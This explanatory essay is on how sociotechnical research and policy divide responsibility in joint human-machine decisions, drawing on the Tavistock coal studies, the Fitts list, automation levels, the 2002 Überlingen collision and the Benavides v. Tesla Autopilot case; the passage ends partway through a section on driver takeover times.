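# Shared decisions between people and automated systems: how sociotechnical research describes them and how policy divides them

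## What it means for a person and a machine to decide together

A joint decision is one whose outcome depends on both a person's judgement and the output of an automated tool. For example, a radiologist reads a mammogram alongside software that marks suspicious areas, or a call screener in a child protection office looks at a risk score before deciding whether to send an investigator. Such decisions usually happen inside an organisation, which chose the tool, wrote the rules for using it and set the user's hours and targets. Sociotechnical researchers study the people, tools, rules and organisation as one unit because they hold that none of these explains the outcome alone. Much law and policy addresses the narrower question of whether the human or the machine made the decision.

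Suppose a delivery driver follows a route on a phone down a narrow street past a school, gets stuck behind the afternoon buses and delivers the parcels late. The driver turned the wheel and could have gone straight on. The software had ranked the possible routes and displayed only one. Its developers had chosen to minimise travel time, and their data didn't include school buses. The delivery company asks drivers who leave the displayed route to explain why at the end of the shift, and it plans the day so tightly that they have no time to compare maps at a junction. If any one of these things had been different, the van might have taken another street. The driver, the software, the developers and the company each had a part in the decision, and whoever later picks one of them to blame is making a separate choice.

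The question is easier to answer in five parts. What did the person contribute, and what did the machine? Who could have changed the outcome, whether by configuring the tool or by using it? How did the rules divide the work? Whom did a court, an employer or the public then hold responsible? What did designers or lawmakers introduce in response? In the delivery van example, the answers point to different people, since the manager who wrote the rule about leaving the route had considerable power over the outcome but the driver will get the complaint. The same five questions apply to a mid-air collision, a refused insurance claim or a programmer's approval of code that an AI system wrote.

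### Coal mines and the word "sociotechnical"

The word "sociotechnical" comes from research on British coal mining. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, dates the idea to 1949, when he worked at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, a London centre for applied social research that he had helped to found. Coal was then the country's chief source of power, and the government had just nationalised the mines. Productivity lagged behind mechanisation. Men were leaving for factory jobs, absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20 per cent, and disputes were frequent even though conditions of employment had improved.

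The machines had changed how the work was organised. In the unmechanised pits, small groups had been responsible for the entire cycle of getting coal. Chen and Metcalf add in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, a brief for policymakers from the research institute Data & Society, that these teams were stable and paid by weight, so each team saw at once what its effort had brought. Mechanisation introduced the longwall method, in which the men worked along a single very long face. Trist and the former miner Ken Bamforth, in their original 1951 paper on the subject, describe a cycle spread over three shifts. One shift cut into the coal, another moved the conveyor and extended the roadways, and a third, the fillers, shovelled the loosened coal on to the conveyor. Each man now had one task. No group had charge of the whole cycle, so supervisors had to coordinate it from outside, and by Trist's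 account the supervision became coercive. Fillers had to cope with a badly cut face because the men who had cut it had gone home.

A contrast between coal faces in one pit prompted the theory. Bamforth, then on a fellowship at the Institute, returned to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found men working a new seam, the Haighmoor, in a different way. Better roof control had made it possible to work a short face. The area general manager had devised the technical scheme, and the men, with their union's support, had proposed how to staff it. Groups swapped roles and shifts among themselves and managed their own work with very little supervision. Trist reports low absenteeism, few accidents and high productivity there, while conventional faces in the same pit clearly had the industry's usual troubles.

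Chen and Metcalf describe the research as a consulting job for a mine owner disappointed with his new machinery. Trist, who was there, gives a more complicated account. The National Coal Board, the state body that ran the industry, had earlier asked the Institute to compare a good mine with a bad one, but the researchers were unwelcome at the coal face when they came on the Board's behalf. They got in because Bamforth introduced them to the local management and union.

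Trist gives no figures for the Haighmoor seam, which differed from its neighbours in its technical conditions as well as its organisation, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the groups. His inference does not depend on knowing this, though. Engineers of the time designed whatever organisation the technology seemed to require, and everyone concerned accepted this as a rule. The Haighmoor men had more advanced mechanisation than their predecessors, yet they had recovered the self-regulation of the hand-working days. One such seam is enough to show that the machinery had not dictated the organisation.

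Employers had also tried improving relations between people without changing the work. At the Glacier Metal Company, where a Tavistock colleague of Trist's did research, progressive personnel policies and far-reaching changes in how managers and workers dealt with each other did nothing to close the gap at the bottom of the hierarchy. Trist attributes this to the structure of the jobs, which nobody had changed. So the researchers came to treat people and equipment as two parts of one system, and economic performance and job satisfaction as results of how well the parts fitted together.

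Trist, Higgin and colleagues, in *Socio-Technical Approach*, applied the method to pits in North West Durham at several levels of mechanisation, and others applied it to the Indian textile industry. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, still cite the 1951 mining paper among the foundations of research on people who work with AI. Chen and Metcalf complain, fairly, that policy documents often leave the word "sociotechnical" undefined or use it for anything messy. They would reserve it for a method that explains how a technology turns out by examining the machine and its social setting together. On that view, a developer's responsibility extends past deployment, because much of what determines the outcome happens afterwards.

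### The Fitts list

In the year that Trist and Bamforth published their study of the miners, ten American psychologists completed a research plan for the future of air traffic control, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951). They started from the individual parts of the system and addressed which tasks should go to people and which to machines, a problem engineers call function allocation. They answered it with two lists of abilities, which later readers combined and named the Fitts list.

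| People surpass machines in | Machines (of 1951) surpass people in |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Performing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for long periods and recalling the relevant part | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
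| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Some of the entries rest on measurement. The human eye can detect the flare of a match fifteen miles away on a dark night. To measure speed, experimenters blindfolded and disoriented pilots in the air, then showed them their instruments and asked them to level the aircraft. The pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to begin moving the controls. Fitts and colleagues admitted that other statements were little better than informed opinion, and added that nobody could foresee what machines engineers might build later. They were wise to be cautious, because they also wrote that no one had built a machine that could reason inductively, from a mass of data to a general principle. Machine learning systems are now built to find general patterns in masses of data.

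Besides their list, Fitts and colleagues imagined a range of roles for the human controller, from no controller at all to people doing most of the critical work with the help of better displays and computers. In between, a person might monitor an automatic system, or perform certain critical functions while machinery did the rest. They distrusted monitoring most, because people who watch for long periods while little happens become bored and inattentive, and sometimes fall asleep. An alarm does not solve the problem, because a controller cannot take over sensibly without knowing the current and recent state of the traffic.

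So Fitts and colleagues proposed having machines monitor people instead of the reverse. Their example was equipment that would make it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. They also wanted human tasks to be active and interesting in themselves, because activity keeps people alert and their skills in use. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted the study, warned in his foreword that readers might dispute the claim that people make poor monitors, and Fitts and colleagues listed it among the hypotheses that still needed testing.

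### Ten levels and four stages

A two-column list invites a yes or no for each task. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who were writing about remotely controlled undersea vehicles, offered a scale of ten levels instead. In paraphrase:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of alternatives.
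3. It narrows the set down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. It acts, and then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and its own program determines whether to inform the person.
10. It decides and acts with no regard to the person.

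The delivery driver's phone is at level 4. A self-driving van that took the proposed turning unless the driver pressed a button within five seconds would be at level 6.

A single number for the level of automation can't show that engineers have automated one part of a task heavily and left another part untouched. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore divided the task into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A phone giving driving directions ranks high on the first two stages, since it collects positions and traffic reports and predicts travel times without any help from the driver. It ranks somewhere in the middle on selection, because it suggests one route, which the driver can refuse. It ranks at the bottom on action, because the driver steers.

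The four stages are more useful than the ten levels for working out what went wrong. The school buses dropped out at the stage of acquiring information, where the driver had no part. The driver could refuse only later, at the stage of selection, with very little to judge the suggestion by. But neither scale accounts for the company. If refusing a suggestion means the driver has to give an awkward explanation, the suggestion works much like an order, but the software still counts as level 4.

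### Why replacing one part changes the rest

*MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, a 2002 paper by Sidney Dekker and David Woods, argues that automation changes what people do, and that it removes one human weakness but creates other strengths and weaknesses, often ones that the designers did not foresee. The paper rejects the assumption, encouraged by the list and the scales, that an engineer can move a task from a person to a machine and leave the rest of the work unchanged. "MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", and legal scholars have since named the policymaker's version of the mistake the "MABA-MABA trap".

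Fitts and colleagues had come across a good example, though they treated it as a matter of training costs. Air traffic centres had recently received new flight-progress boards, and most had arranged them so that the assistant could not see what the controller was doing. The assistant could therefore no longer help with much of the controller's work or learn the job by watching. The old boards had made this on-the-job training possible, but nobody listing their functions would have thought to include it. Without it, the aviation authority faced the prospect of opening special schools.

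Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, gave the objection its best-known form in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that designers automate because they consider operators unreliable, but then leave operators the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are mostly monitoring the system and taking over when it fails. People are bad at monitoring, and taking over requires skills that fade when operators rarely have to intervene. The better the automation works, the more training its human backup is likely to need. Fitts and colleagues had already noted that a pilot who routinely uses automatic landing equipment may lose the ability to land by hand. Bainbridge added that such losses happen because the automation works well, so making it more reliable does not prevent them.

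Deirdre Mulligan and Helen Nissenbaum, who study technology, law and ethics, extended the argument from performance to values. They use the word "handoff" for the transfer of a function from one component of a system to another, such as from a person to software. They argue that even when the new component does the old job equally well, one should ask what else the transfer changed: who now has the information, who can give reasons, and who answers for mistakes. Suppose that before the phones came in, a dispatcher who knew the town gave out routes by radio. The phone's routes may be better on average, but a driver can't argue with it as they could with the dispatcher.

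Experimenters can detect some of these side effects if they look for them. Yasseri and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Shirado and others in which pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles in a task that required coordination. The researchers varied whether the vehicles had automatic braking or steering and whether the drivers could communicate. They tracked who made concessions to whom over successive rounds, including after they switched the assistance off. The assistance affected reciprocity between the drivers, which a measure of immediate driving performance would not have shown.

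If the parts alter each other in this way, it may be better to study them as a pair. Erik Hollnagel and Woods proposed doing so, and from the early 1980s they developed the idea of a joint cognitive system, which is a person and a machine analysed together by what they achieve as a pair. In the van example, an analyst would ask whether the driver and phone together keep control of the journey: whether they notice trouble ahead, find an alternative and recover from a wrong turn. The analyst draws the boundary to suit the problem, and for a late parcel would probably include the dispatcher. The idea is closely related to distributed cognition, the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins's account of thinking that spreads across several people and their instruments. The practical weakness of judging the pair as a whole is that an engineer with a fixed budget does not learn which piece to build.

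In 2014, Joost de Winter and Dimitra Dodou asked why the Fitts list had survived six decades of criticism. They judged it as a scientific theory, which can omit a great deal and still be useful, and considered it a good approximation. The list is simple, anyone can interpret it, and it applies to many kinds of work. Above all, they argued, it captures the main regularity in the history of automation, which is that engineers automate a task when a machine does it better than a person and have little reason to do so otherwise.

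Their defence holds for the choice of whether to automate a narrow task with a measurable result, such as the arithmetic a phone does for a driver. It does not answer the complaint of Dekker, Woods and Bainbridge, which concerns the work left for the person after the engineer has made that choice. Applying the list mechanically would also have troubled Fitts and colleagues, who compiled it. If machines are given every function they perform better, the person soon has nothing to do but monitor, a role that Fitts and colleagues warned against in the same chapter.

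### Following the machine and departing from it

The job left to the person is often to accept or refuse a machine's suggestion, and people go wrong at it in a predictable way. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output despite evidence that it is wrong, or to miss what it fails to flag. A driver makes the first kind of error by entering a closed road because the phone shows it as open, and the second by never looking out for buses because the phone shows no delay.

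Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick produced both errors in a laboratory in 1999. Students carried out a simulated flying task, some with an automated aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable and the rest with only the instruments. Those with the aid missed events when it did not prompt them, and they followed its recommendations even when indicators they knew to be accurate contradicted it. The group without the aid did better at the monitoring task. Students on an unfamiliar task are weak evidence of how often professionals make such errors, but Mosier and other colleagues had already observed the same kinds of errors among airline pilots in a simulator, so experience does not remove them.

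An override is a person's decision to depart from the tool's output. The ability to override is the usual safeguard against automation bias, but it guarantees little on its own, because people can override correct outputs as well as wrong ones. How often they override also depends on the consequences they face for doing so. A delivery driver who has twice had to explain a detour will think hard before taking a third, even when they can see a reason for it on the road.

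People can hold this power over one decision or over many. A human in the loop takes part in an individual decision that an automated tool also shapes. Human oversight is a person's duty or power to monitor an automated system and to correct or stop it. The driver is in the loop on every trip. A dispatcher exercises oversight when they see that a dozen vans are late on the same street and can remove that street from every route. The dispatcher can fix the recurring problem but may never see the bus in front of one van.

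### The human or the machine

Many laws and policies ignore these distinctions and rely on a binary framing, a rule or argument that treats a decision as either the human's or the machine's. Under such a rule, the choice of street counts as the delivery driver's because the driver could have gone straight on. If the company had removed that option, the choice would count as the software's, and a different set of duties might apply. The company's timetable and its rule about detours do not affect the classification in either case. The binary framing is a poor description of how the van came to be on that street, but policymakers have respectable reasons for using it.

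Policymakers need a clear rule that works in thousands of organisations that no official will ever visit. A firm can record whether an employee approved a decision before it took effect, and an inspector can check that record, whereas a researcher might need months to establish how much the employee's judgement counted compared with the software's ranking and the firm's targets. But a firm can satisfy a rule that only requires approval with a signature. Ben Wagner, who studies technology policy, uses the term quasi-automation for a process in which the person only rubber-stamps the result.

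Policymakers also want a named person to be responsible. Software cannot lose a licence or answer questions at a hearing. If responsibility belongs to a whole arrangement, everyone in it can point to someone else. A named decision-maker has a personal motive to take care and gives the injured party somebody to pursue. Engineers have wanted this too. Fitts and colleagues held that an efficient traffic-control system must clearly divide primary responsibilities among the people in it. But they also held that the best-informed person should normally make the decision and that the system must not overload anyone. A legal rule can name a person who is neither well informed nor able to keep up. Chen and Metcalf would rather hold developers, deployers and regulators all accountable for how a technology works in use. This reaches more of the people with power over the outcome but makes it harder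 to say which of them should pay.

The remaining reason is respect for the people a decision affects. Someone who could lose a benefit, a job or custody of a child may reasonably want the case to be considered by another person, who can hear objections and recognise circumstances that no designer thought of. On this view, human involvement has value in itself, even where it does not make decisions more accurate on average. This argument supports requiring a human decision-maker with the time to listen and the authority to change the result much more strongly than it supports requiring only that a human be present.

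## A controller and a warning system give opposite orders over Überlingen, 2002

Airline pilots have shared their work with instruments for longer than people in most professions. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), Hutchins draws on more than 100 flights he observed from the cockpit to examine one small task that crews perform before every landing. A wing shaped for fast flight cannot hold an aircraft up at low speed, so as the crew slow down they extend panels called slats and flaps to change the wing's shape in stages. Each stage has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight. A crew that slows down too far before the next extension risks losing lift close to the ground.

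On the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, the pilot who is not flying looks up the speeds for the flap settings almost half an hour before landing, while the workload is still light. The pilot reads the aircraft's weight from a gauge and finds the matching card in a booklet. At 122,000 pounds, the card gives 227 knots as the minimum before any extension and 128 knots for landing with the flaps fully extended. The pilot leaves the card where both can see it and reads the speeds aloud, and each pilot slides small markers around their own airspeed dial to match. When the needle nears a marker, the pilot flying calls for the next flap setting, and the other checks the speed and moves the lever. On the final approach, they compare the markers with the card and with each other's dials.

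Hutchins argues that the markers spare the pilot from having to remember a number, because seeing whether a needle has reached a marker is a different and easier job. In his view they do nothing for the pilot's memory, though most people would call them a memory aid. Even a complete theory of human memory would therefore fail to explain how the flaps come out at the right speeds. So Hutchins analyzes the whole cockpit rather than the pilot, and traces the speeds from gauge to card to voice to dial. This method is called distributed cognition. It is also practical, because a researcher can't look inside a pilot's head but can observe much of what passes between the pilots and their instruments.

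The arrangement also catches mistakes, because the same speeds are on a card, on two dials and probably in two pilots' memories. An error in one place shows up as a disagreement with the others, and the crew usually have minutes to resolve it. In July 2002, a crew over southern Germany had a few seconds to resolve a disagreement between their plane's warning system and an air traffic controller.

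### How TCAS works

Controllers keep aircraft apart by assigning them different heights and routes. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a last resort for when that fails. It uses a computer and antennas aboard the aircraft and needs no equipment on the ground. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), on the Überlingen collision, by the German accident investigators (BFU), describes how it works. TCAS sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. It calculates the other aircraft's distance from the delay of the reply and its bearing from the direction of the reply. Every second it recalculates the time until the two aircraft are closest.

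At cruising height, TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" when that time falls below 48 seconds. The crew should then look for the other aircraft but not yet manoeuvre. If the aircraft are still due to pass too close vertically at 35 seconds, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb", and a green band on a dial marks the required rate. The designers assume that the pilot will disconnect the autopilot, start the manoeuvre within five seconds and reach 1,500 feet per minute. A crew that does this will be roughly 700 feet higher or lower by the time the paths cross. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two computers coordinate to order one crew to climb and the other to descend, which doubles the gap.

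The warning system's advisory is level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because the computer suggests one action and the pilot carries it out. But the advisory works as planned only if a second crew, whom the pilot has no time to consult, follows the matching advisory. The controller has no part in this exchange, and in 2002 learned of an advisory only when a pilot reported it, because nobody had yet activated the radio link that could send advisories to the ground.

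### The last minute

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev 154 was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew, and a Boeing 757 with two pilots was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels. They were approaching each other at right angles near Lake Constance, both at about 36,000 feet, in German airspace managed by a Swiss control centre in Zurich. Investigators used the flight recorders, radio recordings and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer to reconstruct what happened next.

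| Seconds before collision | Controller | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | | "Traffic, traffic" | "Traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Begins ordering the Tupolev to descend | Instructor tells the pilot to descend | |
| 36 | Finishes the order | "Climb, climb" sounds as the pilot starts down | "Descend, descend" sounds, and the pilot obeys |
| 29 | Repeats the order | Instructor acknowledges it | Descending |
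| 22 | | Descending | "Increase descent" sounds, and the pilot obeys |
| 19 | Gives the wrong position for the Boeing | Instructor searches the wrong side of the sky | Descending |
| 13 | Answering another aircraft | Descending | Crew report a "TCAS descent" |
| 8 | | "Increase climb" sounds | Descending |
| 0 | | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

Five people were in the Tupolev's cockpit. The pilot at the controls was an experienced commander flying under the supervision of an instructor, who had the final authority and worked the radio. The crew had noticed the Boeing on their TCAS display more than two minutes before the collision and expected to have to avoid it. The instructor passed on the controller's order to descend before the controller had finished speaking.

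A copilot who had no duties on that flight, sitting behind the commander, objected. He said of the TCAS, "It says climb." The instructor replied, "He is guiding us down," meaning the controller. "Descend?" the copilot asked. The commander eased back on the control column, which the BFU interprets as an adjustment to a steep descent and not an attempt to climb. Then the controller, who had heard no acknowledgement, repeated his order, and the discussion stopped.

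The Boeing's copilot had left his seat for the lavatory twelve seconds before the first alert. The captain, alone at the controls, disconnected the autopilot within two seconds of the advisory and began to descend. The crew could not report the descent straight away because the controller and the Tupolev's crew were using the frequency. By the time the Boeing's crew got through, the controller had turned to an Airbus crew calling on another frequency and did not hear their report.

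The two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board, because one crew followed the controller and the other followed the warning system, TCAS. The investigators conclude that the controller's instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the TCAS advisories would also have prevented it if both crews had obeyed them.

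### One controller and two screens

The controller gave his order about a minute too late to preserve the required distance between the aircraft. His employer had rostered two controllers that night, but the other one had gone to rest in a lounge, out of earshot. Management had known about this unofficial practice and tolerated it for years. The controller who stayed was doing both the radar and planning jobs, along with some of the supervisor's.

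Meanwhile, technicians were changing the software that divided the airspace into sectors. They had switched the radar to a reduced mode to do this, which disabled the visual conflict warning on the controller's screen. Nobody had told him he would lose it. The BFU calculates that the warning would have appeared two and a half minutes before the collision, when a single routine instruction would have resolved the conflict. A separate audible alert sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room heard it.

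The technicians had also switched off the main telephone system, and the backup had a fault. An Airbus was arriving late at nearby Friedrichshafen, and the controller tried seven times to phone the tower there. He handled the Airbus from a second workstation, moving between two screens set to different scales. Controllers in Karlsruhe, whose own conflict alert was working, saw the two aircraft converging and tried eleven times to phone him. Their rules did not allow them to instruct aircraft in his airspace without first reaching him. The investigators agree that a general warning on the emergency frequency would probably have caused only confusion.

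The management had assigned an expert to stand near the controller and act as a link with the technicians, but the controller mistook him for another technician. An assistant knew there was a mobile phone on the supervisor's desk but did not mention it. Like the landing speeds in Hutchins's cockpit, the approaching conflict would ordinarily have been visible in several places: on the radar, in the visual alert, to a second controller, and to neighbouring centres that could telephone. The company had allowed nearly all of these checks to lapse on the same night without assessing the risk.

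### What the manuals told the pilots

Whether the Tupolev crew broke a rule depends on which passage of their manual is applied, because the passages conflict. One described keeping a lookout and correctly following controllers' instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, and TCAS as an additional instrument. Another prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS advisory. A table of responses listed the climb under recommendations. The manufacturer's guide, available to crews in English and Russian, presented TCAS as a backup to air traffic control but also required pilots to follow a TCAS advisory when it conflicted with a controller's clearance.

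The international rules were no clearer. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, left pilots free to exercise their "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict. It warned against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory, but the warning appeared in an attachment to a volume of mainly technical specifications. Controllers were not to interfere once a pilot had reported an advisory. None of these rules covered a controller who gave an order without knowing about an advisory.

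Clearer guidance had been available since 1998, when European regulators advised pilots who receive conflicting instructions to follow TCAS, though their leaflet did not bind either airline. The Boeing's operator based its training on similarly clear American guidance, and its pilots had practised responding to advisories in a simulator. The Tupolev's pilots had passed a TCAS course but had never practised in a simulator, because their airline had none equipped with TCAS. Russia did not require TCAS on domestic flights, and according to the airline, neither pilot had ever received a real alert.

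A near-collision in Japan had exposed the same ambiguity seventeen months earlier. On 31 January 2001 a trainee controller confused two Japan Airlines flights and told a Boeing 747 to descend when he meant a DC-10. TCAS then advised the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's captain followed the controller's order and the DC-10's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. The 747 dived at the last second, injuring about a hundred people aboard, and the aircraft missed each other by little more than a hundred metres. ICAO had still not settled which instruction should take priority when the Tupolev left Moscow.

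### Who answered for it

According to the BFU, the immediate causes were that the controllers did not notice the conflict in time and that the Tupolev crew descended against the advisory. It also identifies systemic causes, which were the contradictory rules on TCAS and the management's acceptance of a night shift with one working controller. German law limits such investigations to preventing accidents and excludes blame, so the BFU did not divide responsibility among the parties. Skyguide, the company that ran the Zurich centre, still drew the widest criticism. It accepted the findings about its controller training and safety management, FlightGlobal reported in *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

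In 2007 a Swiss district court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide and acquitted four others. It gave three managers suspended prison sentences and fined the fourth person convicted. Vitaly Kaloyev, an architect who lost his wife and two children on the Tupolev, had stabbed the controller, Peter Nielsen, to death at Nielsen's home near Zurich in February 2004, three months before the investigators published their report.

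The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Nielsen only partly fits this description. He could have separated the aircraft with one instruction at almost any time in the preceding few minutes, and he agreed to his colleague's absence. But he had no control over the broken telephone, the missing alert or the order that TCAS was giving to the Boeing, and he did not know about the last two. The Swiss court blamed the people who had planned that night's work rather than Nielsen. After the 2001 incident, by contrast, Japanese courts convicted the trainee and the controller supervising him.

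### Giving the warning precedence

ICAO changed its procedures in November 2003. A pilot who receives a resolution advisory must now follow it immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The pilot must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory.

The argument for this order of precedence is that TCAS has better information than the controller or the pilots in the final half-minute. TCAS recalculated every second, while the radar picture in Zurich refreshed every twelve, and the Boeing's descent became visible on it only eight seconds before the collision. The controller also could not know what TCAS had advised. At the moment of the advisory, the Boeing would have looked to the Tupolev's crew about as wide as a one-euro coin ten metres away, and in the dark, with no horizon for comparison, they could not judge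 its height. The BFU accepts in principle that a pilot should have the final decision, but observes that the pilot has no better basis for it than TCAS can give. Fitts and colleagues wanted the best-informed person in the system to decide, but for these few seconds the two aircraft's TCAS computers are better informed than any person.

The rule removes the ambiguity, but pilots still have to follow it. In 2007, James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory reported on radar recordings of how pilots in the Boston area responded to advisories. Only 13 per cent responded as promptly and firmly as the designers had assumed, while 63 per cent went the right way but too slowly or too gently, and 24 per cent went the opposite way. These figures are too old and too local to give today's rate, but IATA, the airline association, and Eurocontrol have since issued joint guidance on using flight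 recordings to check compliance, so both seem to consider the problem unresolved.

Manoeuvring against an advisory is more dangerous than ignoring it and flying level. If one crew flies level, the other crew's manoeuvre still opens a gap of several hundred feet, but a crew that goes the wrong way can close that gap. The Boeing's captain followed his advisory, as the rule now requires of every pilot, but doing so made him no safer.

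Some advisories are hard to obey. The Tupolev's advisory came in the same second that its pilot pushed the nose down, so following it meant reversing a manoeuvre that the instructor had just ordered. Another advisory, "adjust vertical speed, adjust", required pilots to climb or descend more gently but did not state a direction, and some climbed or descended more steeply instead. An advisory to descend may conflict with a warning that the ground is too close, and the ground warning then takes priority. The precedence rule is therefore one part of a longer ranking of alarms, which pilots have to apply from memory in about five seconds.

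### Changing the equipment

Engineers have dealt with some of these difficulties by changing TCAS. The version aboard both aircraft could reverse an advisory if a crew went the wrong way, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing stayed too close in altitude as they descended to meet this condition. A modification developed before the accident would have changed the Boeing's advisory to a climb, and Eurocontrol's simulation found that this would have separated the aircraft sufficiently if the Boeing's crew had obeyed. Improved reversal logic eventually reached airliners in TCAS version 7.1, which also replaced the confusing "adjust" message with "level off". European regulators required it on existing airliners only from December 2015.

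Airbus went further and let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre, starting with the A380 in 2009. The pilots monitor it and can disconnect it. Automating the manoeuvre should remove slow and wrong-way responses, including hesitation from hearing two orders at once. It also gives crews less practice at flying the manoeuvre by hand, which they must still do if the autopilot is off or fails. Bainbridge's warning about fading skills applies here. A handover from autopilot to crew can also go wrong quickly, as it did in 2009 when the crew of Air France 447 lost control after the autopilot disconnected.

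Another approach is to display TCAS advisories on controllers' screens, as some air traffic services now do, using the kind of link that was inactive in 2002. This can stop a controller from unknowingly contradicting TCAS, but there is little time to react. Going by the refresh times in the investigators' report, the Zurich radar picture would have updated about four seconds after the advisories and three seconds before the controller repeated his order. In those three seconds, he would have had to notice a new symbol, understand it and stay silent. The symbol would also have shown him only what TCAS had advised the Tupolev's crew to do, not whether they were doing it.

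## Dividing fault between driver and manufacturer in Benavides v. Tesla

Unlike the professional crews over Überlingen, who had passed a course on their warning system, anyone with a driving licence can buy a car that helps with the steering without having to be trained to share the work with it. After dark on 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S that he had owned for about three months. He had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's package of driver-assistance features. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, had stopped to look at the stars and were standing beside the Tahoe. The crash killed her and left him with broken bones and a brain injury.

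McGee, the driver, settled with Benavides's family in 2021. Her estate and Angulo also sued Tesla, and a federal jury in Miami had to divide the fault between McGee and Tesla.

### What the driver's foot overrode

Autopilot combined two functions. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control managed the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead, and Autosteer kept it in its lane. Judge Beth Bloom's pretrial *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the largely undisputed facts. Card Sound Road is a two-lane rural road, mostly unlit, where the cruise control would not go above 45 miles per hour. McGee wanted to go faster and pressed the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control's speed limit but left Autosteer working. Sixty-six seconds before the crash, the car displayed a message that the cruise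 control would not brake while he kept his foot on the pedal.

McGee had been on hold with an airline when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. At that point he was controlling the speed and the car was steering. The car's sensors detected the stop sign, the line at the junction, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. The car sounded no collision warning and did not apply the emergency brakes, although both systems could work at up to 90 miles per hour. Autopilot switched off 1.65 seconds before impact with a visual alert, and no reason was recorded.

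The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled the emergency braking. If it had, the car did what its designers intended; otherwise, it failed to brake for something it had detected. Even the plaintiffs' engineering expert, Alan Moore, did not firmly claim that the emergency brakes should have come on.

McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at his speed. Both sides accepted that in the last five seconds he was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash. Tesla's opportunities to prevent it had come earlier. If a driver ignored repeated warnings to keep their hands on the wheel, the car disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive, which Tesla calls a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He often got Autopilot back by pulling over and shifting into park and then back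 into drive, after two and a half minutes on average. On the trip that ended in the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another.

### What the driving-automation levels ask of the driver

SAE International, the engineering society formerly called the Society of Automotive Engineers, grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. This scale is separate from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels.

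| SAE level | What the automation does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest and supervise |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road constantly and respond to hazards |
| 3 | Drives in certain conditions | Take over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives in certain conditions and brings itself to safety if something fails | Nothing in those conditions |
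| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing |

Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver must notice every hazard, including any the automation misses. The large change in responsibility comes at Level 3, where the driver no longer has this duty. Yet a Level 2 car can steer and keep its speed for long stretches, so its driver may have as little to do physically as a Level 3 driver. The Level 2 driver's main job is monitoring, and Fitts and colleagues suspected in 1951 that people monitor badly.

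Manufacturers assign a system's SAE level according to how they intend people to use it, so the level is not evidence that drivers can supervise the system as required. The level does make it easy to treat responsibility as binary, since a company can point out that the driver of any Level 2 car was responsible by definition. Tesla relied on SAE guidance that lets a Level 2 driver choose when to use the automation. The plaintiffs replied that, under the same guidance, only a Level 5 system can work without limits on where and when.

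### How long drivers take to regain control

Researchers have mostly studied cars that ask the driver to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 such studies in 2019 and found an average takeover time of just under three seconds, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from less than one second to almost twenty. Drivers took longer when holding a device or looking at something other than the road. They responded faster to a sound or vibration than to a visual alert alone.

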